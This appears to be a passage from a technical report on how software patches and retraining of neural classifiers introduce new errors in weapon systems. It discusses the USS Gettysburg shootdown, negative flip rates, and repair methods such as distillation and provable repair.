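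*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a mature commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, 39% were incorrect. The developers and reviewers often knew too little about the code, and 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved. That last result is worrying for a weapon that stays in service for decades, because the engineers who wrote the original rules will often have left.

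An incorrect fix may leave part of the old fault in place or introduce a new one, and the overall rate of incorrect fixes does not separate the two. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of security flaws that needed several patches, describes examples of both. In one case, developers added a check on device names that rejected most valid names and created a new way to disable the system, so they had to issue another patch. The study recommends testing whether the original attack still works, whether normal functions still work, and whether the fix has created new faults. It also notes that security researchers often treat patched code as safe in their datasets, which is a mistake when the patch is faulty.

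More recent figures from the Firefox web browser suggest that the problem persists. *RippleGUItester* (2026) found that 11,910 code changes, or 12.2% of all changes, introduced new bugs despite code review and regression testing. The true share is probably higher, because some bugs go undetected and developers do not always link a bug to the change that caused it. But the 12.2% covers new features and reorganised code as well as fixes, so it does not show that developers have improved since Yin and colleagues' study.

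These figures do not carry over directly to weapons. Weapon developers may test a patch more thoroughly than browser developers do, and the Army did catch Patriot's IFF regression in PDB-8 before the release reached the field. But millions of people use Firefox every day and quickly run into faults that testers missed, while a Patriot battery may go years without facing the conditions that would reveal a bad patch. The studies also count how many changes went wrong, not how much each one affected. A wrong patch can still be narrow, for example if it sets a threshold to the wrong value.

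### The USS *Gettysburg* shootdown

On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed an aircraft just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second missed another by one or two aircraft lengths. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at the carrier's group that night.

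The *Gettysburg* uses Aegis, a weapon system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with many parts blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the most detailed account of the equipment faults. The ship's IFF sometimes displayed old data, sometimes did not show Mode 5 replies, and sometimes failed to match its replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships share radar data. TWZ writes that a working IFF would have identified the jets properly, but the sailors on watch did not know it had failed.

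Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable for weeks. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that it went down for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shootdown. The crew believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they tagged the two jets as "unknown". The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was having problems.

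Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation as finding that sailors across the carrier's group still had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Once the firing began, the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

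The official explanations give the equipment very different weight. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to poor joint training, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not firmly challenge a decision when they should have. It does not mention software. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. But when the investigators judged the captain's decision to fire, they listed the condition of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances. They blamed him most heavily, and the Navy had replaced him about a month after the shootdown. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much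 on the accuracy of the ship's technology, a habit Hawley also found in Patriot crews two decades earlier.

Navy officials told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF problem was in how IFF worked with other systems, and that it affected ships across the fleet. They said they had worked aggressively to fix the software, but that the wider repair work was still under way. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Officials did not say how much of that it spent on IFF, or what the engineers changed.

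A fault of this kind is hard to trace with change-impact analysis. An engineer can follow a value through one program fairly reliably, but when an IFF reply has to match a track that another ship sent over a network, the relevant code sits in several systems, probably maintained by different companies. An engineer who changes how one system timestamps its data may have no access to the code that uses the timestamps. The patch also goes to many ships at once, which removes the fault everywhere if the patch works but would spread any mistake in it just as widely.

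The Navy left much of the rest to training, with 15 new initiatives led by its surface warfare development centre. But some of the human errors involved software faults. Sailors had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the watch did not know that its IFF data were unreliable. Better reporting would help, and so would a display that warns the crew when IFF data are out of date, like the cockpit warning that the British board wanted after the Tornado's loss. No such change appears in the published accounts.

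No public test result shows that the IFF fix works, either. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, for fiscal 2025, describes a March 2025 test on the USS *Chosin*, a cruiser of the same class as the *Gettysburg*, in which tracking exercises revealed performance problems in Aegis and the Cooperative Engagement Capability. Problems with the ship's hull and machinery cut the test short. DOT&E also judged one recent Aegis release unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability, and still had concerns about the stability of the display and radar software. The report does not mention the IFF fault or identify the release the *Gettysburg* was running. The Navy expects to finish operational testing of this generation of the software in fiscal 2027, after which DOT&E will issue a classified report.

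## What else changes when a neural classifier is retrained to remove an error?

Retraining a neural network to remove one error usually changes its answers on many images that have little to do with that error, improving some answers and worsening others. In experiments on a standard collection of photographs, 3% to 9% of test images went from a right label to a wrong one after an update, though the network often became more accurate on average. There seem to be no public figures of this kind for weapons.

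### From one failure to a new training set

In a hypothetical case, a drone's network labels a tractor towing a folded crop sprayer as a rocket launcher. Engineers would usually collect images of the failure, label them, add similar images, retrain the network, compare its average accuracy with the old network's, and release it.

The images needed for retraining may be lost. For example, a one-way attack drone without a radio link destroys its recording when it hits the target. Engineers also hear mostly about errors that somebody noticed. A strike on a tractor may make the news, but people may never find out that the network mistook a real launcher for a tractor. If engineers correct mainly the false alarms, they may gradually make the network worse at finding targets. Even when images survive, a hundred video frames of the same tractor in the same light are little more useful for retraining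 than one.

Somebody then has to establish what was in the picture, which can be hard after a strike. If the label is wrong, the network learns a new error. Engineers also have to decide whether the tractor belongs in an existing class, such as "civilian vehicle", or needs a new one, which can change how the network assigns images to the existing classes.

To add similar images, engineers have to guess what misled the network. Suppose it was the sprayer's long boom, but the added pictures all show tractors in green fields. The network can then reduce its training errors by learning that objects in green fields are not launchers, and it will miss launchers parked in fields. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar case in medicine, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily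 on the ink marks doctors had drawn around the suspicious ones.

The choice of training images also affects how many negative flips, or new errors, retraining introduces. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) enlarged a training set in rounds and controlled which images they added. Images that the network had labelled correctly both before and after the previous update caused the fewest flips but did little for accuracy. Images that it had labelled wrongly both times improved accuracy more but made the network's answers less stable. The images added to correct a failure are largely ones that the network gets wrong.

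A large batch of tractor images also changes the mix of classes in the training set. In another experiment, Benkert and colleagues used 15 classes and cut the training images for some of them from 500 to 100, so that the training and test sets no longer had the same mix. Negative flips then became more common as the training set grew, whereas they had become rarer with balanced classes.

### Why the effects spread

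A neural classifier uses the same early layers for every class. These layers turn the pixels into features, such as edges and textures, and the final layers combine the features into a score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A change to the early layers that lowers the launcher score for the tractor therefore also changes the features of every other image.

For a small training step, a formula gives the approximate size of this side effect. If the step reduces the loss *L* on image *a*, the score *s* of some class on another image *b* changes by

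$$\Delta s(b) \approx -\eta \, \nabla s(b) \cdot \nabla L(a)$$

Here η is the size of the step. Each ∇ is a list of the rates at which the score or the loss changes as each weight increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the products. The score on image *b* stays the same only if the products sum to zero. Scores on images that look alike tend to depend on the same weights in the same way, so a correction made on one tractor can carry over to tractors the network has never seen, which is what the engineers want. It can also carry over to real launchers that resemble the tractor.

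Training also minimises the average loss over all the examples. Suppose the training set has 100,000 images, and a change to the weights makes the model classify 200 tractors correctly but misclassify 150 other images it previously got right. If the losses are of similar size, the average loss falls and training keeps the change. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out that the usual loss depends only on the true label and the new model's confidence. A new error therefore adds no more to the loss than one the old model also made.

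Engineers can retrain the network from its present weights or from scratch. Starting from the present weights, called fine-tuning, is quicker and keeps the new network closer to the old one. But if they train only on the new images, the loss doesn't include errors on the earlier ones, and the network may forget what it learned from them. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989, after a small network that had learned to add one to a number lost much of that ability while learning to add two.

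A more recent experiment shows how average accuracy can hide forgetting. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small pixel changes calculated to cause a wrong label. The researchers fine-tuned one of these networks on ordinary images, with a term in the loss meant to limit negative flips. Its error on ordinary images fell from 12.89% to 6.77%, but its error on adversarial images rose from 40.65% to 66.10%, which a test on ordinary images alone would have missed.

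The usual way to guard against forgetting is to train on the old and new images together, but a drone maker that started from somebody else's trained network may not have the old images.

Chance plays a larger part if engineers retrain from scratch. Training begins with random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Yan and colleagues estimated from this that replacing one network with the other would cause 5.2% negative flips, meaning that about 2,600 of the 50,000 test images would go from right to wrong. An engineer who retrains from scratch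 to correct an error on one tractor can expect similar random changes, in addition to any caused by the tractor images.

Adding a class can also make correct labels easier to overturn. The margin of an image is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class, and the label is right as long as the margin is positive. Suppose a launcher scores 6 as a launcher and 4 as a lorry, which gives a margin of 2. If engineers add a class for farm machinery and the launcher scores 5 there, the margin shrinks to 1. The label is still right, but a shift in the scores half as large can now make it wrong.

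Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, illustrate this with a small network that sorts pictures into ten classes. Adding a class for dogs interfered with the class for cats, which look similar. They also tested a vision transformer, a newer design, on a collection with 100 classes. They trained only its final layer, first on half of the classes and then on all of them. The error on the original classes rose from 13.28% to 19.44%, and 7.08% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. Since the earlier layers stayed the same, these flips came from the new classes competing with the old ones in the final layer, not from changes to shared features.

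### Counting the new errors

Average accuracy measures only the difference between what an update gains and what it loses. Yan and colleagues formalised a measure of the losses alone, the negative flip rate (NFR), and a relative version that allows for how accurate the two networks are:

$$\mathrm{NFR}=\frac{N_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{NFR_{rel}}=\frac{\mathrm{NFR}}{(1-E_{\text{old}})\times E_{\text{new}}}$$

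*N* is the number of test cases, the numerator above it is the number of negative flips, and *E* is an error rate. The denominator of the relative rate is the share of negative flips expected if the two networks' errors were unrelated. A relative rate of 100% would mean that the new network fails at the same rate on cases the old one got right as on cases the old one got wrong.

One of the updates that Ricci and colleagues tested shows what an improved average can hide. Their old network was a ResNet-18 that they had trained on 500 of the ImageNet classes. The new one was a larger ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch on all 1,000, without any measure to prevent negative flips. On the original 500 classes, the error fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, an improvement of 3.23 percentage points. But 6.14% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. For the error to fall all the same, the share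 that flipped from wrong to right must have been

3.23% + 6.14% = 9.37%

ImageNet has 25,000 test images for 500 classes, so the update corrected about 2,340 images and caused new errors on about 1,535. More than a quarter of the new network's errors (6.14 out of 22.32 percentage points) were ones the old network had not made. If the two networks' errors were unrelated, we would expect 16.6% of the images (0.7445 × 0.2232) to flip from right to wrong. The actual figure was 6.14%, a relative rate of about 37%, so the networks tended to fail on the same images, but far from always.

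The table gives results for other updates on ImageNet, again made without trying to reduce negative flips. The error rates in the two rows from Ricci and colleagues are for the original 500 classes.

| What changed | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Relative rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except chance (ResNet-18 trained twice) | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 30.48% | Yan and colleagues |
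| Twice as many images per class, from scratch | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 19.47% | Yan and colleagues |
| Twice as many images per class, from the old weights | 28.58% | 24.92% | 3.28% | 18.42% | Yan and colleagues |
| Larger network (ResNet-18 to ResNet-50) | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 27.12% | Yan and colleagues |
| Twice as many classes, same design (ResNet-18) | 25.55% | 28.40% | 9.15% | 43.30% | Ricci and colleagues |
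| Twice as many classes and larger network | 25.55% | 22.32% | 6.14% | 36.92% | Ricci and colleagues |

Adding images to existing classes is the closest of these to an ordinary correction, and it caused the fewest negative flips. Starting from the old weights reduced them a little further, but the new network was also slightly less accurate. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of classes, starting from the old weights helped much less, with a negative flip rate of 7.96% compared with 8.05% from scratch.

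Doubling a training set is a much bigger change than adding a few hundred tractor images, so light fine-tuning on a small batch would probably flip fewer images than these experiments did. Retraining from scratch would not bring the same reduction, because over 6% of images in the first row flipped with no change in the data.

Engineers cannot easily tell beforehand which images will flip. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tended to occur on images that networks were uncertain about, but uncertainty did not clearly separate them from other images. Adding training data does not reliably reduce negative flips either. Benkert and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they added labelled images, but negative flips became rarer on a dataset with 10 classes and more common on one with 100.

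### What is known about weapons

No armed force or manufacturer appears to have published a negative flip rate for a targeting network, and there does not seem to be a public one for civilian networks that classify satellite or aerial images. The ImageNet figures show that the problem exists, but not how large it is in a weapon.

A targeting network may have ten or twenty classes instead of a thousand, which should reduce negative flips. When Benkert and colleagues enlarged the training set in their harder collection, negative flips became rarer with 5 or 20 of its 100 classes but more common with 50 or 100. Angioni and colleagues still found negative flips with ten classes whenever they replaced one of seven networks with another, even when the new one was more accurate. In the ten replacements they examined most closely, the rate was between 1.35% and 4.09%. These networks were developed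 independently, not retrained from one another, so a modest correction might cause fewer negative flips.

A negative flip rate can't exceed the new network's error rate, so a network that is wrong on 1% of cases has at most 1% negative flips. But the error rate on a battlefield may be far higher than the one measured on a test set. Military data are also likely to be unbalanced, with many pictures of common lorries and few of a rare launcher. In the experiment by Benkert and colleagues, unbalanced data made negative flips more common over time.

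The measure also counts every flip equally. In a weapon, mistaking one type of enemy tank for another may not matter, but mistaking an ambulance for a tank could kill people. An update with few negative flips could therefore be more dangerous than one with many. The developer would have to count dangerous flips separately, and the test set may contain very few examples of the rare kinds.

An update can also let an enemy deceive the network in ways that previously failed. Angioni and colleagues counted the images on which the old network withstood their attack and the new one did not. These made up roughly 2% to 6% of the test images, even when the new network was more resistant on average. The attacks changed individual pixels, which is harder to do to a real vehicle than to a digital picture, but camouflage that failed against the old network could still work against its replacement.

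### Equal test results, different behaviour

A test set can show negative flips only under the conditions it contains. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. The developer gets one of these networks by chance, and it may behave differently from the others when conditions change.

To test this, the team trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet identically except for the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network one standard deviation above that average classified about 22% of the pixelated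 images correctly, and one the same distance below it about 17%. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the pixelated ones. Accuracy varied much less under some other changes, such as altered brightness, where the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

The networks also disagreed more in unfamiliar settings. On photographs that show everyday objects in unusual positions and places, two of the networks gave different labels 50.9% of the time, compared with 24.5% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Some of this is expected, because the networks mislabelled most of the unusual photographs and could do so in different ways. But a larger model first trained on 300 million images showed the same pattern, with 25.3% disagreement on the unusual photographs and 9.4% on the ordinary ones.

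The medical example is closer to a change of sensor on a weapon. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in pictures of the retina, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage. The networks' accuracy varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on pictures from familiar types. Two of the networks had almost the same calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. The test with the new camera used only 287 pictures, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

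If a weapon requires 90% confidence before it recommends a shot, a change in calibration changes when it recommends one, even if the engineers keep that threshold. Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier use. If the old network had worked for a year in snow and smoke and with replacement cameras, the retrained one might match it on the original test set but would not have been used in those conditions. Engineers would have to test it in them, and in any others they never listed because the old network happened to work there.

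ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and is far less capable than today's largest models, but older and smaller designs are still relevant because a small drone has to run its network on a small computer. The networks in these experiments only labeled pictures. A drone's network also has to find the object in the scene, and an update could make it worse at that too.

### Releasing the update to people who knew the old model

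When a person approves the network's recommendations, an update can also make that person's experience with it out of date. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which paid online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI assistant recommended an answer, which workers could accept or pass up for a guaranteed correct answer that earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned them 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost them 16. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when it failed, for example on blue squares.

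After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers got a new version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. Workers earned more if the new version made no new kinds of error. If it failed on objects that the old version had judged correctly, they did worse than workers who kept the less accurate version, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

The game was deliberately artificial. The objects' true labels were random, so nobody could become an expert, and Marvin's failures followed a simple visible pattern. Errors in a real network would usually be harder to learn, so a crew might have less useful experience to lose. But the workers found out after every object whether Marvin had been right. A Patriot crew may go years without a real engagement and would have little chance to discover that the network now failed in different cases.

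Researchers have since examined related questions without repeating this experiment exactly. In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023, final version 2025), Mohanty, Lim and Luther studied people who used face recognition to identify photographs from the American Civil War. In an online experiment, participants worked through eight photographs without knowing which of two models they were using or whether it had changed. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo identification website kept diaries for two weeks while they switched between the old model and the new one. Mohanty and colleagues report that people had trouble noticing updates and formed conflicting theories about how the models differed.

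Telling users about an update is therefore sensible but may not be enough. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. In another, simply telling users that a model had been updated helped restore their trust after a failure. The second result is useful but also worrying for weapons, because crews could regain confidence without learning which errors remain.

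When engineers change a simple hand-written rule, they can tell the crew exactly what changed, for example that tracks moving at 200 to 300 metres per second no longer count as missiles. After retraining a network, they can list the negative flips they found in testing and describe any pattern in them. If Patriot used a neural network to classify tracks, Army instructors would have to check after each retraining whether the past errors they teach from still showed where the network goes wrong.

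## Can retraining or editing be confined to the error?

Retraining and editing can be only partly confined to the error. Some retraining methods break fewer of the cases the network used to get right. In experiments, the better ones removed between an eighth and three quarters of these new errors, called negative flips. Engineers can also calculate a change to the weights that is certain to correct chosen images, or attach a small patch that leaves the network's output unchanged for almost every other input. These guarantees hold only for inputs that somebody has listed or described in numbers, and nobody knows how to describe every tractor with a folded sprayer in pixels.

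### Copying the old network where it was right

The usual precaution against forgetting is replay, which means training on the old and new images together, and it helps a lot. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) tested ways to correct the errors that AlexNet, an early image network they had reduced to ten classes, made on 50 photographs. Fine-tuning without the old data lowered the network's accuracy from 83.1% to 66.9%. Retraining with the old data lowered it only to 82.1%, but the network still misclassified two of the 50 photographs after 100 passes.

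Replay doesn't stop negative flips, though. When Ricci and colleagues doubled the number of ImageNet classes, their untreated network trained on all the old images as well as the new ones, and 9.15% of the test images still flipped from right to wrong.

Replay works through the true labels alone. Distillation adds a second term to the loss, which measures how far the new network's scores are from the old network's. Plain distillation also copies the old network's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues designed a version that copies most strongly where the old network was right. They call it focal distillation, and it minimises

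$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \big[\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{old network right on } x_i)\big]\, D_i, \qquad D_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z_{\text{new}}(x_i) - z_{\text{old}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Here *L*<sub>class</sub> is the usual loss on the true labels, and *z* is a network's list of class scores for image *x*<sub>i</sub>. *D*<sub>i</sub> is half the sum of the squared differences between the old and new networks' scores. The bold 1 equals one if the old network labelled the image correctly and zero otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the whole term. Yan and colleagues mostly used α = 1 and β = 5, so a given difference from the old network is penalised six times as heavily on images the old network labelled correctly as on those it got wrong.

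They also tried ensembles, which average the scores of several networks trained from different random starts. Averaging cancels much of the chance variation between training runs. They used one ensemble as the old model and another as the new one, with no term in the loss to make the two agree. The table shows their ImageNet results, using whichever of their two ways of measuring *D* produced fewer flips.

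| What changed | Treatment | New error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except chance | None | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Nothing except chance | Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Nothing except chance | Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |
| Twice as many images per class | None | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Twice as many images per class | Focal distillation | 24.77% | 2.85% |
| Twice as many images per class | Ensembles | 22.09% | 2.75% |
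| Twice as many classes | None | 23.65% | 8.05% |
| Twice as many classes | Focal distillation | 24.14% | 7.07% |
| Twice as many classes | Ensembles | 21.98% | 6.72% |

Focal distillation removed 64% of the flips when the two networks differed only by chance, 28% when the new one was trained on more images, and 12% when it was trained on more classes. It seems to work well against flips caused by randomness in retraining, but much less well against those caused by learning from new data. Correcting a weapon always involves new data, so the lower figures are more relevant.

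Distillation also loses some of the improvement the update was meant to bring. With twice as many images, the distilled network made about 565 fewer new errors on the 50,000 test images than the one trained without distillation, but about 560 more errors in total, so it must have left roughly 1,125 more of the old network's mistakes uncorrected. Whether this is acceptable depends on which mistakes they are. An air force whose pilots have learned where the old network fails might accept it, but distillation would be a poor choice if the uncorrected mistakes included the one that prompted the update.

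The new network could easily keep calling tractors launchers, because with α = 1 the distillation term still pulls it towards the old network's wrong scores on those images. Setting α to zero limits distillation to images the old network had right, but when Yan and colleagues did this (with β = 1), 5.25% of the test images still flipped, compared with 3.90% for plain distillation. Giving more weight to the images the old network had right does not always help either, since raising β to 20 produced more flips (6.94%) than no treatment. An engineer could presumably leave just the tractors out of the distillation term, but similar-looking images would still pull the new network towards the old error.

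Ensembles avoid this because they don't copy anything, and their flips kept falling as Yan and colleagues added networks, even after accuracy had levelled off. But 16 networks need about 16 times the computing, which a small drone can't spare, and the old model has to be an ensemble too. A method called ELODI moves the extra computing to the factory by training a single network to match an ensemble's average scores. When Ricci and colleagues tested it with eight new networks and one old one as teachers, it reduced negative flips from 9.15% to 7.61% and gave the lowest overall error of any method in that comparison, 32.13%.

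### Protecting the old classes when a new one arrives

Ricci and colleagues' own method, margin-preserving training, deals with the crowding that new classes cause, as with the launcher that scores 6 in its own class and 5 in the new one for farm machinery. Their method gives every new class a head start of *k* points during training and removes it before the network goes into use:

$$L_{\Delta} = -\log \frac{e^{\,z_y + \Delta_y}}{\sum_i e^{\,z_i + \Delta_i}}, \qquad \Delta_i = \begin{cases} k & \text{if class } i \text{ is new} \\ 0 & \text{if class } i \text{ is old} \end{cases}$$

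Here *y* is the image's true class, and without the Δ terms the formula is the standard classification loss. With *k* = 1.5, the value used for ImageNet, training treats the launcher's farm-machinery score as 6.5. Because this is higher than 6, training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Once the head start is removed, the launcher has a wider margin than it otherwise would.

The tractor pays for this. It gets the same 1.5 points in training, so the network can label it correctly on weaker evidence, and in use it is then more likely to lose to the launcher class. Used alone, the head start reduced negative flips to 7.71% but raised the overall error from 32.88% to 34.13%. Ricci and colleagues therefore also trained a reference network on all the classes in the ordinary way, and distilled from both it and the old network:

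$$L = L_{\Delta} + \lambda L_{\text{FD}}(\text{old network}) + \lambda L_{\text{FD}}(\text{reference network})$$

*L*<sub>FD</sub> is the focal distillation term. On ImageNet, the full method reduced negative flips from 9.15% to 6.09% and left overall error almost unchanged, at 32.76%. A variant that compared raw scores instead of probabilities reduced negative flips to 6.02%, but its overall error was 34.12%, more than a percentage point higher than without treatment.

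The treated update made the network slightly better on the original 500 classes, lowering its error from 25.55% to 24.68%, whereas the untreated update had made it worse. But about 1,520 of the 25,000 test images for those classes, or roughly 6%, still went from right to wrong, compared with about 2,290 without treatment.

The method did better in two other tests. When the new network was also larger, negative flips fell from 6.14% to 3.79%, or 3.49% with the variant. When Ricci and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer, negative flips fell from 7.08% to 3.26%. The developer has to find a good value of *k* by trial, and the best value differs between datasets. If a correction only adds images to existing classes, no class gets a head start, so the method reduces to distillation.

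Angioni and colleagues apply the same idea to deliberate deception. Their training also uses two reference networks, a newer one that is more resistant to adversarial examples and the old one for those images where it withstood the attack. They prove that, with such a constraint, the result still approaches the best the chosen design can do as the number of training images *n* grows, at the usual rate of 1/√*n*. The proof concerns average performance, so it gives no assurance about any particular vehicle.

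The same limitation applies to every method described so far, because training minimises a loss summed over all the images. Yan and colleagues found negative flips even among the images the new network had trained on. Their experiments, and those of Ricci and colleagues, measured general updates and did not check whether one chosen error had been corrected, so an engineer would still have to test the new network on the tractor after distilling.

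### Calculating a repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, took the opposite approach, requiring the right answer on chosen inputs and looking for the smallest change to the weights that gives it. Earlier attempts were extremely slow. One method ran for days on a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions and could repair only three inputs.

It was slow because each weight does two jobs. Most image networks consist of units that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Changing a weight alters how strongly later units respond, but it can also switch units on or off, and the output then follows a different formula. Sotoudeh and Thakur separated the two jobs by keeping two copies of the network. An untouched copy determines which units are on, and the engineers edit only the other copy, which calculates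 the scores. If they change the weights of a single layer there, the output for a fixed input *x* is exactly

$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x \Delta$$

where Δ is the list of weight changes and *J*<sub>x</sub> holds the amount by which each output moves per unit of change in each weight. Requirements such as "the tractor score must be at least the launcher score" then become linear inequalities in Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that commercial software solves quickly even with many thousands of variables.

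Their worked example is a network with one input and one output. It returns −0.5 for the input 0.5, where the output should lie between −1 and −0.8, and −1 for the input 1.5, where it should lie between −0.2 and 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the changes to three weights in the first layer, the conditions are

$$-1 \le -0.5 - 0.5a \le -0.8, \qquad -0.2 \le -1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c \le 0$$

The solution with the smallest total change is *a* = 0.6, *b* ≈ 1.13 and *c* = 0, which gives outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2. Both outputs are at the edge of their permitted ranges because moving them further inside would require a larger change. Similarly, unless the engineer asked for a safety margin, the smallest repair for a tractor would only make the tractor's score equal to the launcher's.

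If no change to that layer can meet the conditions, the software proves it. Fine-tuning can't prove this, because a failed run may only mean that the engineer chose poor settings.

### What the repair does to other images

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how a repair affects accuracy on inputs outside the repaired set. Generalisation is the rise in accuracy on similar inputs, and drawdown is the fall in accuracy on dissimilar ones. A good correction to the tractor error would have high generalisation, so that it covers other tractors, and drawdown near zero.

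They tested this on SqueezeNet, a compact image network with 727,626 weights and other parameters, cut down to nine classes. It was right on 93.6% of ordinary photographs but on only 18.6% of a collection that networks often get wrong. They repaired up to 752 of the difficult photographs at once:

| Photographs repaired | Drawdown, provable repair | Drawdown, fine-tuning (two settings) |
|---|---|---|
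| 100 | 3.6% | 8.2% and 10.2% |
| 200 | 1.1% | 9.6% and 9.6% |
| 400 | 5.1% | 11.1% and 13.8% |
| 752 | 5.3% | 13.4% and 15.4% |

The 752-photograph repair took less than ten minutes and corrected every photograph, as the method guarantees. The software found a repair in seven of the ten layers tried, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the last.

These drawdown figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each layer separately and reported the repair with the lowest drawdown, using the same roughly 500 photographs to choose the layer and to measure the drawdown. As with average accuracy, newly correct answers can also mask new errors in drawdown, and they did not report a negative flip rate.

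The difficult photographs had nothing in common, so Sotoudeh and Thakur could not use them to measure generalisation. They could measure it on handwritten digits blurred by artificial fog, which had reduced a small network's accuracy to about 20%. They repaired the network on whole lines of images, each running from a clear digit to the same digit in full fog. Each line contains infinitely many images, but a ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions, within which the same units are on and the output follows a single linear formula. If the scores meet a linear condition at both ends of a stretch that lies within one region, they meet it everywhere in between, so 100 lines could be covered by checking 16,024 points.

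The repaired network classified digits correctly at every level of fog on those 100 lines. On 10,000 other foggy digits, its accuracy rose from 19.5% to 62.4% or 65.5%, depending on which layer was changed, while accuracy on clear digits fell by 2.4% or 5.9%. Even with the repair's mathematical guarantee, the network still misclassified more than a third of these foggy digits. Fine-tuning at its better setting raised accuracy on them to 79.5% and lost 3.2% on clear digits, but at its worse setting it lost 31.4% on clear digits. The calculated repair was therefore more dependable, though fine-tuning with a well-chosen setting corrected more of the foggy digits.

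### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The best-known test case for provable repair is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have trained a set of small neural networks to do its job. Each takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and returns one of five advisories, such as a strong left turn. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a verification program, which searches mathematically for any input that breaks a stated property. One network, with 13,350 parameters, broke a property that permits only two of the five advisories in a certain range of encounters.

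Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired this network, with two compromises. The property covers a range in all five inputs, but the software for finding linear regions could handle only two dimensions in a network of this size, so they repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the range. The property also allows either of two advisories, a choice that can't be written as a linear programme, so at each point they required the one the old network already scored higher.

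The repair took 21 seconds, after which the property held at every point on the ten slices. The team had also collected 5,466 encounters outside the slices in which the old network violated the property. The repaired network handled 5,176 of these (94.69%) correctly. It also handled correctly all of another 5,466 encounters that the old network had got right. Fine-tuning left fewer violations, 216 compared with 290, but it got 650 of the previously correct encounters wrong.

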